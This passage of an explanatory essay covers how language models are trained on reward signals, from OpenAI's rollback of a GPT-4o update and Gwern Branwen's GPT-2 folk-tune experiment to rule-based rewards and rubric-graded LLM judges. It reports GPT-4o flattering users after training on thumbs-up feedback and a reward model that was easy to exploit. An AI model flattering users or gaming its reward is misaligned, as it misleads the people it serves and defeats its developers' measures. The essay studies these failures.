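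Three days after the release began, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with personality, reliability or deception could now block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try certain updates early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised to change its training methods.

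A thumbs-up is a user's judgement of one answer, usually made without seeing an alternative, so the incident isn't a direct failure of pairwise comparisons. It does show that feedback from a product's users can be a worse guide than a more controlled signal. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs data, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed.

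### Small projects

A small team can also spend months collecting comparisons without any benefit. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, describes using code that Ziegler and colleagues released to try to improve a GPT-2 model that wrote folk tunes in ABC, a text notation. Between November 2019 and January 2020, Branwen compiled about 7,400 ratings over 23 rounds of training and sampling.

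In a blind test, Branwen preferred the trained model's tunes in 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44%. Chance could easily produce a result that low if the two models were equally good, but the result makes a large improvement very unlikely. Training did seem to reduce repetition.

Branwen mainly suspects that there were too few ratings, since some of the original experiments used up to 60,000. The story task needed only 5,000, but its continuations were 24 tokens long, while Branwen's tunes could run to 256. The reward model was also inaccurate and easy to exploit. Other possible causes include poor training settings and comparing unrelated tunes instead of different continuations of the same opening.

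A separate failure occurred because a rule written for stories was applied to music. The system was built around human preferences, but a few lines of its code still penalized any text without a full stop. Tunes in ABC notation rarely contain full stops, so every tune got −1 and the model couldn't learn anything until Branwen removed the rule.

Classifiers are attractive for projects of this size because they need no ratings. Some tutorials use a downloadable hate-speech classifier as the reward, just as Hugging Face's tutorial uses a film-review classifier. These tutorials are a good way to learn the method, but if the same classifier also measures the result, a better score shows only that the optimisation worked. Branwen also mentions a 2020 project by Peng and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 with an existing classifier of socially acceptable behaviour. The classifier had learned from a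 children's comic strip and about 1,000 other labelled examples. The trained model violated norms about half as often. Peng and colleagues trained it on science fiction at the same time, so the classifier may not account for all of the improvement.

### What developers combine now

Large developers now combine several reward signals. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI describes signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its written policy for model behaviour, and popular with users. *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that OpenAI has used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini.

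Automatic checks provide much of the training signal in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution. Even there, a correct answer isn't always enough. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses additional rewards for style, consistency or answer length, citing work from Microsoft and Xiaomi. For open-ended tasks, it describes extending the same kind of training by having an LLM judge grade answers against rubrics, although the reward then depends heavily on the judge's quality.

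*DR Tulu* (2025) uses rubric scores to train a model that searches for information and writes long answers with citations. A judge gives each item on a question's rubric 0, 0.5 or 1, and reinforcement learning raises the overall score. A judge can decide whether a research report covers a particular point, even though no automatic check could grade the whole report.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes an experiment that used automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination worked better than either reward alone. Another project replaced programmed checks with rubric items written by experts, and its models, which had 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, got better at following complex instructions.

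Less public evidence is available about how the largest developers combine training signals. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* cites recent technical reports, including ones from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as signs that rubrics, rewards generated by language models and programmed checks all matter in large-scale training. This evidence is second-hand and doesn't show how much weight each signal gets or how much any of them improves the final model.

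These mixtures still use human comparisons. Companies continue to buy them in the weekly batches that Lambert describes, and Mu and colleagues suggest using them for qualities that are hard to write down. For an essay, a rule could penalise slang while a reward model trained on people's choices scores the argument's coherence.
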